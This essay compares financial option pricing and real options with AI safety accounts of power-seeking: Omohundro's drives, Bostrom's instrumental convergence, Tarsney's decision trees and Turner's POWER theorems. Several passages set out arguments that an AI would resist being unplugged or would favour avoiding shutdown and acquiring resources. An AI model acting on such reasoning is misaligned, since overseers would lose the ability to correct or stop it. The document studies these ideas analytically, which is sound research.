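# Financial option theory and agents' futures: what carries over and what does not

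## Options in finance and options open to an agent

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later on terms set now. The underlying is the thing whose value determines what the contract pays, such as a share, a currency or a tonne of copper. Merton (2018), in a dictionary entry on the subject, dates trading in options on common stock from 1973. He describes a pricing theory that has since spread to corporate liabilities and to firms' investment decisions.

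Outside finance, "option" has a looser meaning. People say that a graduate with savings and no fixed plans "has options", and some researchers in AI safety argue that an advanced AI system would keep many futures within reach whatever its final goals. A few define power as having many such futures. These uses do resemble the financial contract, but the theory of that contract depends on conditions that an agent's futures mostly lack (a market, a seller obliged to honor the contract, a known expiry date). Each result therefore needs its own check before anyone applies it to an agent.

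### Choosing after the price is known

A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. The price written into the contract is the strike, and the last day on which the holder can act is the expiry. Using the option is called exercising it, and doing so ends the option. Holders can exercise a European option only at expiry, but an American option on any trading day up to then. According to Saylor Academy's *Defining Options and Their Valuation*, nearly all options on single shares are American and options on indexes are generally European.

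Suppose a share trades at 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 80 in a year, with equal probability, ignoring interest and dividends. An investor who had to commit today to buying it for 100 would gain 0 on average. A call with a strike of 100 lets her wait until she knows the share's value. If it is worth 120, she buys it for 100 and gains 20. If it is worth 80, she doesn't buy it and gains 0, so her average gain is 10. A put with the same strike also pays 0 or 20, and so averages 10. This 10 is an average payoff, not yet a price, because a market price comes from replication, which means copying the option's payoff with a portfolio of traded assets.

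Traders split the worth of an option into two parts. Intrinsic value is what the option would yield if the holder used it now: for a call, the share price minus the strike, or zero if the strike is higher. Time value is whatever the option is worth beyond that. With the average payoff standing in for worth, the same share gives these figures for calls at different strikes:

| Strike | Intrinsic value today | Payoff at 120 | Payoff at 80 | Average payoff | Time value |
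|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the top row, where the strike is 70, the holder will buy whatever happens, so her right to refuse is useless and waiting adds nothing. Time value here is the value of being able to refuse, and it is largest at a strike of 100, where today's price gives her no reason to prefer buying to refusing. Exercising early gives up this time value. Someone who holds an American call with a strike of 90 and exercises it today collects 10 but gives up an average payoff of 15. Even so, the American call can never be worth less than the European one, because its holder can choose to wait until expiry.

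Behind the example stands a general fact. Suppose an agent can take any of several actions, and write $X_a$ for the payoff of action $a$, which depends on how the world turns out. However it turns out, the best action pays at least as much as any particular action $a$. Averaging over the ways the world might go keeps that order, so the average of the best payoff is at least the average payoff of $a$. Since this holds for every $a$, it holds for the one with the highest average:

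$$E[\max_a X_a] \geq \max_a E[X_a]$$

The left side applies when the agent learns before choosing, and the right side when it chooses first. The two sides are equal only when one action is best in every case that could happen, as with the call with a strike of 70.

The proof doesn't require anyone to trade the payoffs or agree on the odds, so this much of option theory holds for an agent with beliefs and a way of ranking results. Good's theorem (1966) is a closely related result in decision theory: free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. In a note in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the same point with two conditions that real situations often break: the agent must not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and other agents must not be able to see into it. For example, learning a fact may leave a negotiator worse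 off if her rival knows that she has learned it. Good's theorem also covers only free information. Similarly, the inequality shows that a late choice is worth at least as much as an early one, but not whether the difference justifies what the agent gives up to choose later.

### What a reachable future is

Applying option theory to an agent requires a model of the agent's situation to take the place of the contract. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a decision tree. At choice nodes the agent picks the branch, at chance nodes the branch is random, with given probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice node. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance determines the outcome, so each strategy amounts to a lottery that assigns a probability to every final outcome. The agent's position at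 a node is the set of all lotteries it could bring about from there, and the position's value for a given goal is the expected utility of the best lottery in the set.

In one tree for the share, the agent decides whether to buy at 100 and then sees the price, so it has two pure strategies, to buy or not to buy. In a second tree, it sees the price before deciding, which gives it four: always buy, never buy, buy only if the price is 120, or buy only if the price is 80. Every lottery available in the first tree is also available in the second, since the agent can ignore the price it has seen. Tarsney argues for the value of information in the same way, and he treats a strictly larger set of lotteries as the simplest sense in which one position gives more power than another.

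The value of the two extra strategies depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants money uses "buy only at 120" and makes 10 more on average than the early chooser. An agent that wanted to lose money would benefit just as much from "buy only at 80". One that cared only about never owning the share would gain nothing, because it could already choose "never buy". The larger set therefore helps agents with some goals, makes no difference to others and harms none. Tarsney proves this pattern for finite trees in general, showing that an agent whose goal is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, is more likely to pick the larger set than the smaller, though not certain to.

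An agent may also accept a risk to get the larger set. In Tarsney's example, it must choose between a weaker position and a gamble that leads either to a stronger position or, with probability $p$, to an outcome it dislikes. In the share example, choosing late (the stronger position) is worth 10 and choosing early (the weaker one) is worth 0. If the bad outcome is a loss of 40, an agent that maximises average money takes the gamble when $10(1-p) - 40p$ is above zero, so when $p$ is below one in five. The risk it accepts is the nearest thing in the tree to the premium that a buyer pays for an option.

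Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, usually work with a different picture, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each state carries a reward $R(s)$. There is no final outcome; the agent moves from state to state without end and tries to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value of a state under the best possible behaviour satisfies

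$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

so it is the reward on the spot plus the discounted average value of wherever the best action leads. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35 now. Alexander Turner and his co-authors work in this setting, and their measure POWER averages the best attainable result from a state over many possible goals.

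A reachable future is a lottery that some strategy brings about from the agent's present node or, in the Markov picture, a state or run of states that some course of action leads to with a probability above zero. This is weaker than a right, because the holder of a call at 120 gets her 20 unless the seller defaults, whereas an agent's future can count as reachable at odds of one in a thousand. Because the odds can be this low, there is reason to compare whole sets of lotteries instead of counting outcomes. The Markov picture also allows an agent to enter a state, leave it and come back, in which case nothing corresponds to exercising an option, which ends it for good.

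### Why many goals seem to call for the same means

The idea that agents with very different goals would want some of the same things has its own roots in economics. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design derived from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and would show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known statement, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro's usual example, retold in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire money, which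 would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing power, which would help it search for moves.

Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and he noted that people have no drive to file their tax returns, although most have good reason to.

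Keeping options open is not on Bostrom's list or among the four groups of drives in Omohundro's 2013 account, but later summaries such as Tarsney's include it by name among the goals that various writers have proposed. It is close to what the older items have in common. In Tarsney's treatment of survival, for example, a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one in which it does nothing further. A surviving agent could (with some idealisation) have that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others to choose from.

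Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then saying it is useful is an uninformative tautology. The objection also has some force against $E[\max] \geq \max E$, which is nearly as hard to deny. Tarsney replies that an elementary result can still be informative, as Good's theorem is, even though information is almost never literally free. But he concedes the larger point that real choices nearly always close some futures while opening others, so one set of lotteries rarely contains all of another. Whether an agent should then prefer the position with "more" futures depends on what those futures are worth and what the agent must give up to get them. Option theory is used to answer this kind of question for contracts.

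### Real options

By then, economists had already applied the theory beyond contracts. Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977). He wanted to explain why firms do not borrow as much as they can, even though debt has tax advantages (Myers 1976, the working-paper version). Part of his answer was that much of what a firm owns is opportunities to invest later, rather than plant or stock, and that these opportunities are in effect call options. The cost of the investment is the strike price, and the value of the finished project is the underlying. Later writers added choices to delay, expand, shrink or abandon a project, and Merton considers the use of option theory on such decisions perhaps the most significant of its more recent extensions.

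The calculation in the share example also applies to a real option. Suppose a firm can build a plant next year for 100, and the plant will be worth 120 or 80 depending on demand. If the firm learns the demand before deciding whether to build, the opportunity is worth 10 on average. Now suppose the firm can learn the demand only by building a first plant today for 105. That plant alone loses 5 on average, but it reveals the demand for a second plant, and the option to build the second is worth 10. Together they are worth 5 on average, so the firm should build the first plant.

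Myers's point about debt was that the value of such an option depends on what its holder will later choose to do. Suppose a firm's only asset is the option to build a plant, and it owes 30, due once the plant is running. If demand turns out high, the shareholders would have to put in 100 to build a plant worth 120. The creditors would take the first 30, leaving the shareholders with 90, so they would decline to build and a gain of 20 would be lost. Values in a decision tree also depend on later choices, since a position is worth its best lottery only if the agent still chooses by the same goal when it gets there. Tarsney states this as a standard assumption, but it is a substantial one for an agent whose goals may change or who shares control with others.

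A real option is a halfway case between a listed contract and an agent's open future. There is usually no market in it, its terms may be vague, and its holder can often influence the underlying, as a manager can improve a project and the owner of a small block of shares cannot improve the company. The features of the financial contract to test on an agent's futures are these:

- Price: buyers and sellers with different outlooks can still agree on what a listed option costs. An open future may have only a worth to the agent who has it.
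- Volatility, meaning how widely the underlying's value is expected to spread over a given time. More of it makes a call or a put more valuable, and the matter to settle is which kinds of uncertainty do the same for an agent.
- Timing, or when to exercise and when to wait, where the step is hard to take back.
- Decay. An option's time value drains away as expiry nears, but many of an agent's futures have no expiry date.
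- Liquidity: the holder of a listed option can sell it instead of using it.
- Gain from disorder, the claim that whoever holds many options profits from turbulence as such.
- Enforceability. A clearing house or a court stands behind the contract, while a rival may simply close off an agent's future.

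## How a financial option gets its price, and why an agent's futures cannot get one that way

The call in the share example had an average payoff of 10. Its market price is also 10, but the calculation behind that price doesn't use the probability that the share will rise.

### Copying the call

The call pays 20 if the share rises from 100 to 120 and 0 if it falls to 80. With interest still at zero, a trader who wants those payoffs without buying the call can borrow 40, add 10 of her own and buy half a share for 50. If the share rises, her half is worth 60, and she has 20 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth 40, which just covers the loan. She has replicated the call for 10.

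At any other price, traders can make a sure profit with no outlay, which economists call arbitrage. If the call sold for 12, they would sell it, spend 10 on the copy, use the copy to pay whatever they owe the buyer, and keep 2. If it sold for 8, they would buy it, borrow half a share from another investor and sell that for 50 (a short sale), and lend out 40. That would leave them 2 today, and in a year the call and the repaid loan would bring in exactly enough to buy back the half share. These trades push the price of the call to 10.

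If the chance of a rise is 70%, the average payoff of the call goes up to 14, but its price stays at 10, because half a share and a debt of 40 still pay 20 or 0 and still cost 10. An investor who believes in the 70% may think the call is cheap, but she won't pay 11 for something she can copy for 10. She should think the share is cheap too, since on her odds it will be worth 108 on average. Beliefs about the odds affect the price of the call only through the price of the share. If enough investors agree with her, they will bid up the share, and once it reaches 104, the same copy of the call costs 12.

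Cox, Ross and Rubinstein (1979), in *Option Pricing*, put this in general form. A share at price $S$ goes to $uS$ or $dS$, the call then pays $C_u$ or $C_d$, and $R$ is one plus the interest rate. The copy contains $\Delta$ shares, partly bought with borrowed money, and its cost gives the price of the call:

$$\Delta = \frac{C_u - C_d}{(u-d)S}, \qquad C = \frac{pC_u + (1-p)C_d}{R}, \qquad p = \frac{R-d}{u-d}$$

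The number $p$ is the risk-neutral probability. It lies between 0 and 1, and the formula uses it as a probability, but it comes from prices, not from anyone's opinion. If the share's chance of rising were $p$, its average return would equal the interest rate, which is all that investors would ask for if they didn't mind risk. In the example $u$ is 1.2, $d$ is 0.8 and $R$ is 1, so $p$ is one half. The earlier average of 10 matched the price only because that calculation happened to assume even odds. Cox and colleagues assume nothing about investors' tastes except that they prefer more wealth to less.

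### From one step to many

A real share can end the year at far more than two prices, so Cox and colleagues string many short steps together. Let the share rise or fall by 20% in each of two periods. It ends at 144, 96 or 64, and the call pays 44, 0 or 0. The calculation starts at the end. After a first rise the call is one step from paying 44 or 0, so it is worth 22. After a first fall it is worthless. Today, then, it is worth 11. The copy has to change along the way:

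| Moment | Share price | Shares held | Debt | Value of copy and call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0.55 | 44 | 11 |
| After a first rise | 120 | 0.917 | 88 | 22 |
| After a first fall | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the share price reaches 120, the trader borrows another 44 to buy more shares. When it drops to 80, she sells all her shares and repays the debt. She adds no money of her own after the first day. For an American option, she also compares the value of holding the option with the value of exercising it immediately at every point in the tree, and uses the higher of the two.

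With two periods, a trader who sells an overpriced call for 13 and buys the copy for 11 may find after the first period that the call is even more overpriced. If she had to close her position then, she could lose money. Her profit is certain only if she can hold on until expiry.

Black and Scholes had already solved the harder case of a price that moves continuously in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (1973), and Merton extended their model the same year. Earlier formulas were similar but contained unknowns, such as the share's expected return or the right discount rate for the option. Case Sprenkle, who published one such formula in 1961, tried to estimate its two unknowns from data but couldn't.

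Black and Scholes got rid of the unknowns by holding shares against options they had sold. In their illustration a share costs \$15, an option on it costs \$5, and the option moves by 50 cents for each dollar on the share. An investor buys one share and sells two options, so her own stake is \$5. If she then leaves the position alone and the share moves by \$5 in either direction, the stake shrinks to \$4.25. If she keeps adjusting the number of options, the risk disappears, and a riskless position must earn the interest rate. From this they derived the price of a European call with strike $K$ and time $T$ to expiry:

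$$C = S\,N(d_1) - Ke^{-rT}N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate, $\sigma$ is the share's volatility, and $N(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The formula does not include the share's expected return.

The derivation depends on what Black and Scholes called "ideal conditions" in the market. Leaving aside dividends and early exercise, which later models handle, it needs:

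- an underlying that people trade, at a price they can observe
- freedom to buy it in any quantity and to sell it short without penalty
- no trading costs (the copy needs constant adjustment, so even small ones add up)
- borrowing and lending at a known interest rate
- a price that moves without jumps, and a volatility that is known and constant.

Stock markets meet these conditions only roughly, and small departures can make the pricing method fail. If the share in the one-step example could also end the year at 100, the call would pay 20, 0 or 0, while half a share with 40 borrowed would pay 20, 10 or 0. No other mix of shares and debt would match the call's payoffs either. Economists call such a market incomplete, because it contains risks that no trade can offset.

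### No market in the underlying

The graduate with savings and no fixed plans might hold a place at a medical school that she can take up next year. If we treat the place as an option, its underlying asset is the value to her of a career as a doctor. That career has no market price, and nobody can buy half of it or sell it short. Shares in hospital companies trade, but their price has little to do with whether she would like the work.

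The difficulty comes more from the lack of a market in her medical career than from her being unable to sell her place. If someone gave her the 120/80 call and forbade her to sell it, she could still turn it into 10 in cash today, because the share has a market. She would short half a share for 50, lend out 40 and keep the remaining 10. A year later, the call and the loan would together pay for the half share she owed. Without a market in her medical career, she can't do the same with her place.

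Nothing then forces two valuations to agree. If the graduate thinks her place is worth 14 and her brother thinks it is worth 6, no third person can profit from the difference. Alexander and Chen (2018), in *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, reach the same conclusion about firms whose projects have no market. A real option on such a project has no unique value, because its value depends on the decision maker's beliefs and attitude to risk. For agents in general the difference can be even wider, because traders all want money and other agents may not. An agent that wants money and one that cares only about never owning the share could agree on every probability and still put different values on seeing the price before they decide.

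Some of an agent's futures do have a market. If an AI system manages a stock of copper that it may sell next year, the theory applies to that choice about as well as it does to a mining company's. But the futures that Omohundro and Bostrom write about, such as staying switched on or keeping one's final goals, are not like copper. (Whether anyone has to honour the agent's access to them is a separate problem.)

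Without a market price, an agent also lacks several tools that option traders use, including implied volatility. Traders often take an option's price as given and solve the formula for the volatility that would justify it. In the one-step example, if the share can rise or fall by the same amount, the call costs half that amount, so a price of 15 would imply a swing of 30 each way. An agent has no quoted price to work from and must estimate the spread of its futures itself. It also has no running valuation of those futures. Adner and Levinthal (2004) point out that financial markets give the holder of a listed option a clear signal of its current value for as long as she holds it.

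The agent also can't hedge by trading to lock in today's value, so it has to bear the risk until the uncertainty resolves. It can't calculate a risk-neutral probability either, because the formula for $p$ requires a market price for the underlying, and there is none. The agent has only its own odds and must allow for its dislike of risk separately.

Someone who puts her own probability in place of $p$ can still value the two-step call by working backwards through the tree, from the last payoffs to the first choice. If she cares only about the average payoff, the call is worth 21.56 to her with a 70% chance of a rise at each step, 11 with a 50% chance and 3.96 with a 30% chance. The value equation for Markov decision processes has the same structure.

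Being able to choose late is also still valuable when the risk cannot be fully hedged. In *Getting Real with Real Options*, Grasselli (2011) studied an investor who can postpone a project and can hedge its risk only partly, or not at all, by trading a financial asset. Even when the project and the asset were uncorrelated, the opportunity to invest was worth more than the project's net present value (the value today of its expected cash flows, minus its cost). He concludes that this extra value comes more from flexibility over time than from the possibility of replication, although it falls quickly as the investor's risk aversion rises.

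### Two methods for a firm's projects

Economists who study investment ran into the same problem with factories and oilfields. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), a standard text, offers two methods. One of them, contingent claims analysis, is a more general name for option pricing by replication. It requires a condition they call spanning, which Borison quotes in *Real Options Analysis* (2003). The price of some asset, or of a portfolio that one could keep adjusting, must be perfectly correlated with the value of the project. Dixit and Pindyck expect this to hold for most commodities, but they doubt it for a new product unlike any existing one or a research venture whose results are hard to predict.

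Where spanning fails, they recommend dynamic programming, in which the firm works backwards through its choices using its own probabilities and discounts later payoffs at a rate it chooses. An agent in a Markov decision process is in this position, since its discount factor $\gamma$ comes from its preferences or the modeller's set-up, not from a market.

Choosing the discount rate is hard because the right rate for an option differs from the share's rate and from one option to the next. With a 70% chance of a rise, the 120/80 call costs 10 and pays 14 on average, a return of 40%, while the share returns 8%. A manager who discounted the 14 at the share's rate would value the call at about 13. A call on the same share with a strike of 70 costs 30 and pays 38 on average, a return of about 27%. Grasselli objects, in the working-paper version of his article, that a single discount rate can hardly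 express a company's whole attitude to risk.

Smith and Nau showed in *Valuing Risky Projects* that option pricing and decision analysis must give consistent results when both are available and people apply them correctly. The disagreement is about projects whose payoffs no traded asset matches.

### Can an estimate stand in for a price?

Thomas Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov proposed a way round the missing twin in a 2001 handbook for managers. The firm estimates the project's present value without any flexibility, treats that estimate as a market price, and then replicates as usual. They called this assumption the marketed asset disclaimer, and reasoned that nothing correlates better with a project than the project itself. If the managers of the firm that can build the 120/80 plant for 100 estimate the plant's value today at 100, they use that figure as the share price and value the right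 to build at 10.

Borison (2005) criticized this method in a review of five ways of valuing real options. His objection, set out at length in the 2003 draft, is that the method makes the values of the project and the option consistent with each other, but both may be far from market prices. He imagines a firm drilling for an unknown number of IBM share certificates. The method would have the firm value them by building a spreadsheet of IBM's business, even though it could look up the share price.

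Borison also ran all five approaches on one undeveloped gas field. The firm could buy and develop the field now for \$175 million, pay \$20 million for the right to do so in two years, or walk away. These are the results in millions of dollars, after subtracting those costs:

| Approach | Main source of the numbers | Field now | Two-year option | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Share price of a similar gas company | −18 | −1 | Neither |
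| Subjective | Managers' estimates, put into the Black–Scholes formula | 50 | 51 | Option |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | The firm's own cash-flow model | 147 | 93 | Field |
| Revised classic | Decision tree with the firm's own odds | 299 | 280 | Field |
| Integrated | Gas markets for the gas price, judgement for the amount of gas | 50 | 105 | Option |

Theory accounts for only part of this wide spread. The classic calculation scales the field by its proved reserves of 100 billion cubic feet, whereas the last three start from the geologists' average of 145 billion. The marketed-asset calculation discounts the field's cash flows at 13%, while the revised classic one uses the riskless rate because it treats the amount of gas as unrelated to the stock market. An analyst could shrink the differences by choosing the inputs more carefully. Still, managers who followed these methods as their proponents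 describe them would get conflicting advice and have no market price to help them decide which to believe. Borison prefers Smith and Nau's integrated approach, which uses market prices for the risks that have them and judgement for the rest.

Copeland and Antikarov (2005), in *Real Options*, agree that a traded twin is impossible to find for most corporate projects, but argue that the project's own net present value is then the best substitute, because it is management's best estimate of what the project is worth. *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* goes further and calls the "not traded" objection "completely unfounded" wherever a firm already uses discounted cash flow. A manager who values an illiquid plant that way has accepted an estimate of what it would sell for, and pricing an option on the plant takes no further assumption.

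This is a fair point against a manager who trusts net present value but is reluctant to use real options, though it is a weaker defence of the resulting number. Borison notes that the "twin" in an ordinary discounted-cash-flow calculation only needs comparable market risk, meaning that it moves with the market to the same degree on average. A twin used for replication has to match the project's return in every state of the world. If the estimate is wrong, nobody can make a riskless trade that would expose the error.

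The substitution becomes circular when it is applied to an agent's own futures. Suppose an agent that doesn't mind risk puts the chance of high demand for the plant at 70%, and so values the finished plant at 108. Replication then values the option at half of 108, less 40, which is 14. The agent would have got the same figure by averaging the payoffs directly, using its own odds. If it dislikes risk and values the plant at 104 instead, the option comes out at 12. This method keeps the two valuations consistent, which a single discount rate might not, but the result reflects only the opinions that the agent put in. A firm's estimate can be wrong about what investors would pay for the plant, but the graduate's career in medicine can't be sold, so there is no such price for an estimate to get wrong.

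## Power measured as the average of the best attainable result

An agent can be well or badly placed to get what it wants even if its futures have no market price. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure this in Markov decision processes, starting from some philosophers' view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word) is the best result an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

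### The formula and a small example

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Each goal is a reward function $R$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best possible behaviour for that goal. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The weights on the later rewards, $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \ldots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the fraction in front gives an average reward per step. $E_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over goals, weighted by a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the modeller chooses.

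The agent picks its best behaviour separately for each goal, so the maximum is inside the average, as on the left side of $E[\max] \geq \max E$. But the average here is over goals, and an agent may well know its own goal. Averaging across goals also requires a common unit for their rewards, which Tarsney's comparison of sets of lotteries does not need.

In their small example, each state's reward is independent of the others and uniform between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is equally likely. Three of the states compare as follows:

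| What the agent can do from the state | POWER | POWER when $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only stay there (a dead end) | $\frac{1}{2}$ | 0.50 |
| Stay, or visit a neighbouring state that sends it straight back | $\frac{2/3 + \gamma/2}{1+\gamma}$ | 0.59 |
| Stay, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there | $\frac{2}{3}$ | 0.67 |

In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. With two states it can stay in, the agent settles in the one with the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below $x$ is $x^2$, so the higher one averages 2/3. In the middle row, the agent can also reach two states, but if it prefers the neighbour, it can be there only every other step. POWER therefore depends on how long an agent can stay in a state as well as on whether it can reach it.

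POWER also reflects whether the agent can undo a step. If the agent can move between two states in one step each way, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ on this scale. A patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, therefore loses almost no POWER by making a move it can reverse in one step. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the loss is at most 0.01.

All these figures depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If the modeller put all the weight on a single goal that rewards only being in the dead end, the dead end would have the highest possible POWER.

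### An option on the best of several assets

A call on the maximum of two shares lets its holder buy whichever share is worth more at expiry, for a fixed strike. Stulz (1982), in *Options on the minimum or the maximum of two risky assets*, gave pricing formulas for European options of this kind, and other economists later extended them to any number of assets. If the strike is zero, the holder receives the more valuable share, and the option's price is the discounted average of $\max(S_1, S_2)$ under risk-neutral probabilities. Similarly, the POWER of a state with two lasting choices is the average of $\max(R_1, R_2)$ under $\mathcal{D}$.

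This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, and Turner and colleagues do not make it. The two calculations have the same form, but a trader can derive her weights from market prices, while the modeller chooses $\mathcal{D}$. The shared form still matters for an agent deciding how many futures to keep.

Suppose an agent has $n$ lasting choices whose rewards are independent and uniform between $m-w$ and $m+w$, so that $m$ is their mean and $w$ is half the width of their range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that all $n$ rewards are below $x$ is $x^n$, and the best of them averages $n/(n+1)$. Stretching that scale to run from $m-w$ to $m+w$ gives

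$$E[\max] = m + w\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With a mean of 100, the expected best is:

| Number of choices | Rewards between 80 and 120 | Rewards between 60 and 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 106.7 | 113.3 |
| 3 | 110.0 | 120.0 |
| 4 | 112.0 | 124.0 |
| 10 | 116.4 | 132.7 |
| 100 | 119.6 | 139.2 |

A wider spread does not raise the average result of an agent with only one future. With two or more futures, doubling the spread doubles the amount by which the average best result exceeds the mean. An agent with two widely spread futures does better on average than one with four narrowly spread futures (113.3 against 112).

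Each further choice adds less than the one before. Going from $n$ choices to $n+1$ adds $2w/((n+1)(n+2))$, which in the narrow column is 6.7 for the second choice, 3.3 for the third and 2 for the fourth. A new choice helps only if it is better than all the others, and the chance of that is $1/(n+1)$. Gains also shrink for any other distribution with a finite mean, as long as the rewards are independent and all follow that distribution, but the ceiling at 120 comes from the uniform distribution. Normally distributed rewards have no ceiling, but the expected best still grows slowly, from about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten choices to about 2.5 with a hundred.

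Correlation reduces the value of extra choices further. If all the rewards are always equal, a hundred choices are worth the same as one. For intermediate cases, suppose that all $n$ rewards are identical with probability $\rho$ and independent otherwise. Any two rewards then have correlation $\rho$, and the gain over the mean is $1-\rho$ times what it would be if the rewards were always independent. At a correlation of 0.9, ten choices in the narrow column are worth 101.6, less than two independent choices. Two choices that always move in opposite directions, so that one gains what the other loses, are worth 110.

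For the graduate with a place at medical school, a place at a second medical school adds little if her main doubt is whether she would like medicine. An offer from a law firm would probably add more, but a count of her offers would rise by one in either case.

An agent also has to be able to find its choices. Turner and colleagues point out that almost anyone could buy the winning lottery ticket by following some course of action, but it would be odd to say that people have the power to win. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but two of them are hard to find because each is reached by only one action among an astronomical number of useless ones. With the same uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that can find the three easy states averages 3/4, and one that can find all five averages 5/6. The holder of a listed option doesn't have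 this problem, because the contract specifies how to exercise it.

### Influence without worth

Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, is closer to counting futures. Turner and colleagues take its definition from Christoph Salge and co-authors, who define it as the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a chosen number of steps later. In a world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. A dead end has an empowerment of 0 bits, two reachable observations give 1 bit, and a thousand give about 10.

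When rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, POWER and empowerment often rank states in the same order, since both rise with the number of lasting choices. The rankings can differ when some futures always have the same reward. Suppose an agent can enter and stay in any of a thousand rooms that differ only in wall color. If its sensors can tell the colors apart, its empowerment is about 10 bits. But if no goal in $\mathcal{D}$ depends on color, all the rooms have the same reward, and the agent's POWER is no higher than in a dead end. Similarly, an option on the best of a thousand shares that always have the same price is worth no more than an option on one of them.

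Turner and colleagues also criticize empowerment on other grounds. It requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two environments have equal empowerment although only one lets the agent choose an early reward and a late one independently. They concede that a modified version might handle these cases.

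### When most goals favour keeping options open

A high average doesn't show what an agent with one particular goal will do, so Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of the word. Reassigning a reward function's numbers to the states in every possible way gives a set they call its orbit. Most reward functions favour one state or action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second.

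A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, which Turner used in a later paper, shows how the counting works. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a piece of fruit in the other four. Whenever an assignment makes death best, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best.

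The general theorem says that keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor, if the environment meets two conditions:

- Everything the agent can do after the narrower action has a counterpart after the wider one. To find the counterparts, the modeller may relabel states by swapping them in pairs.
- No third action gives the agent access to the states that lie beyond either of the two.

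Similar conditions establish which of two states has more POWER. Turner and colleagues admit that real environments will seldom have such exact symmetries, so they add a theorem for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, only the states or cycles in which they can settle matter. Given two sets of such states or cycles, the agents tend to end up in the larger set if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller and neither set overlaps with the remaining places where they could settle. Models usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

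The action that leads to higher POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state that can reach three final states, and another leads to a state that can reach only two of those three. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of goals, because for those goals the first is a detour. Similarly, someone who already knows which share she wants would do better to buy it than to pay for a choice among three.

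### Decision-makers that are not optimal

These theorems are about agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, which trained systems seldom do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The paper covers any procedure that makes decisions according to an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if its settings can be permuted so that every setting favouring $A$ becomes one favouring $B$.

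If $n$ such permutations exist and never produce the same setting twice, then in each orbit at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof only requires matching each setting that favours $A$ with $n$ different settings that favour $B$. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2. The result covers agents that maximise utility, agents that choose at random and many in between, but not a procedure that picks death whatever its settings. Similarly, an option to choose is worth more than its best fixed alternative only if the holder's decision responds to the payoffs.

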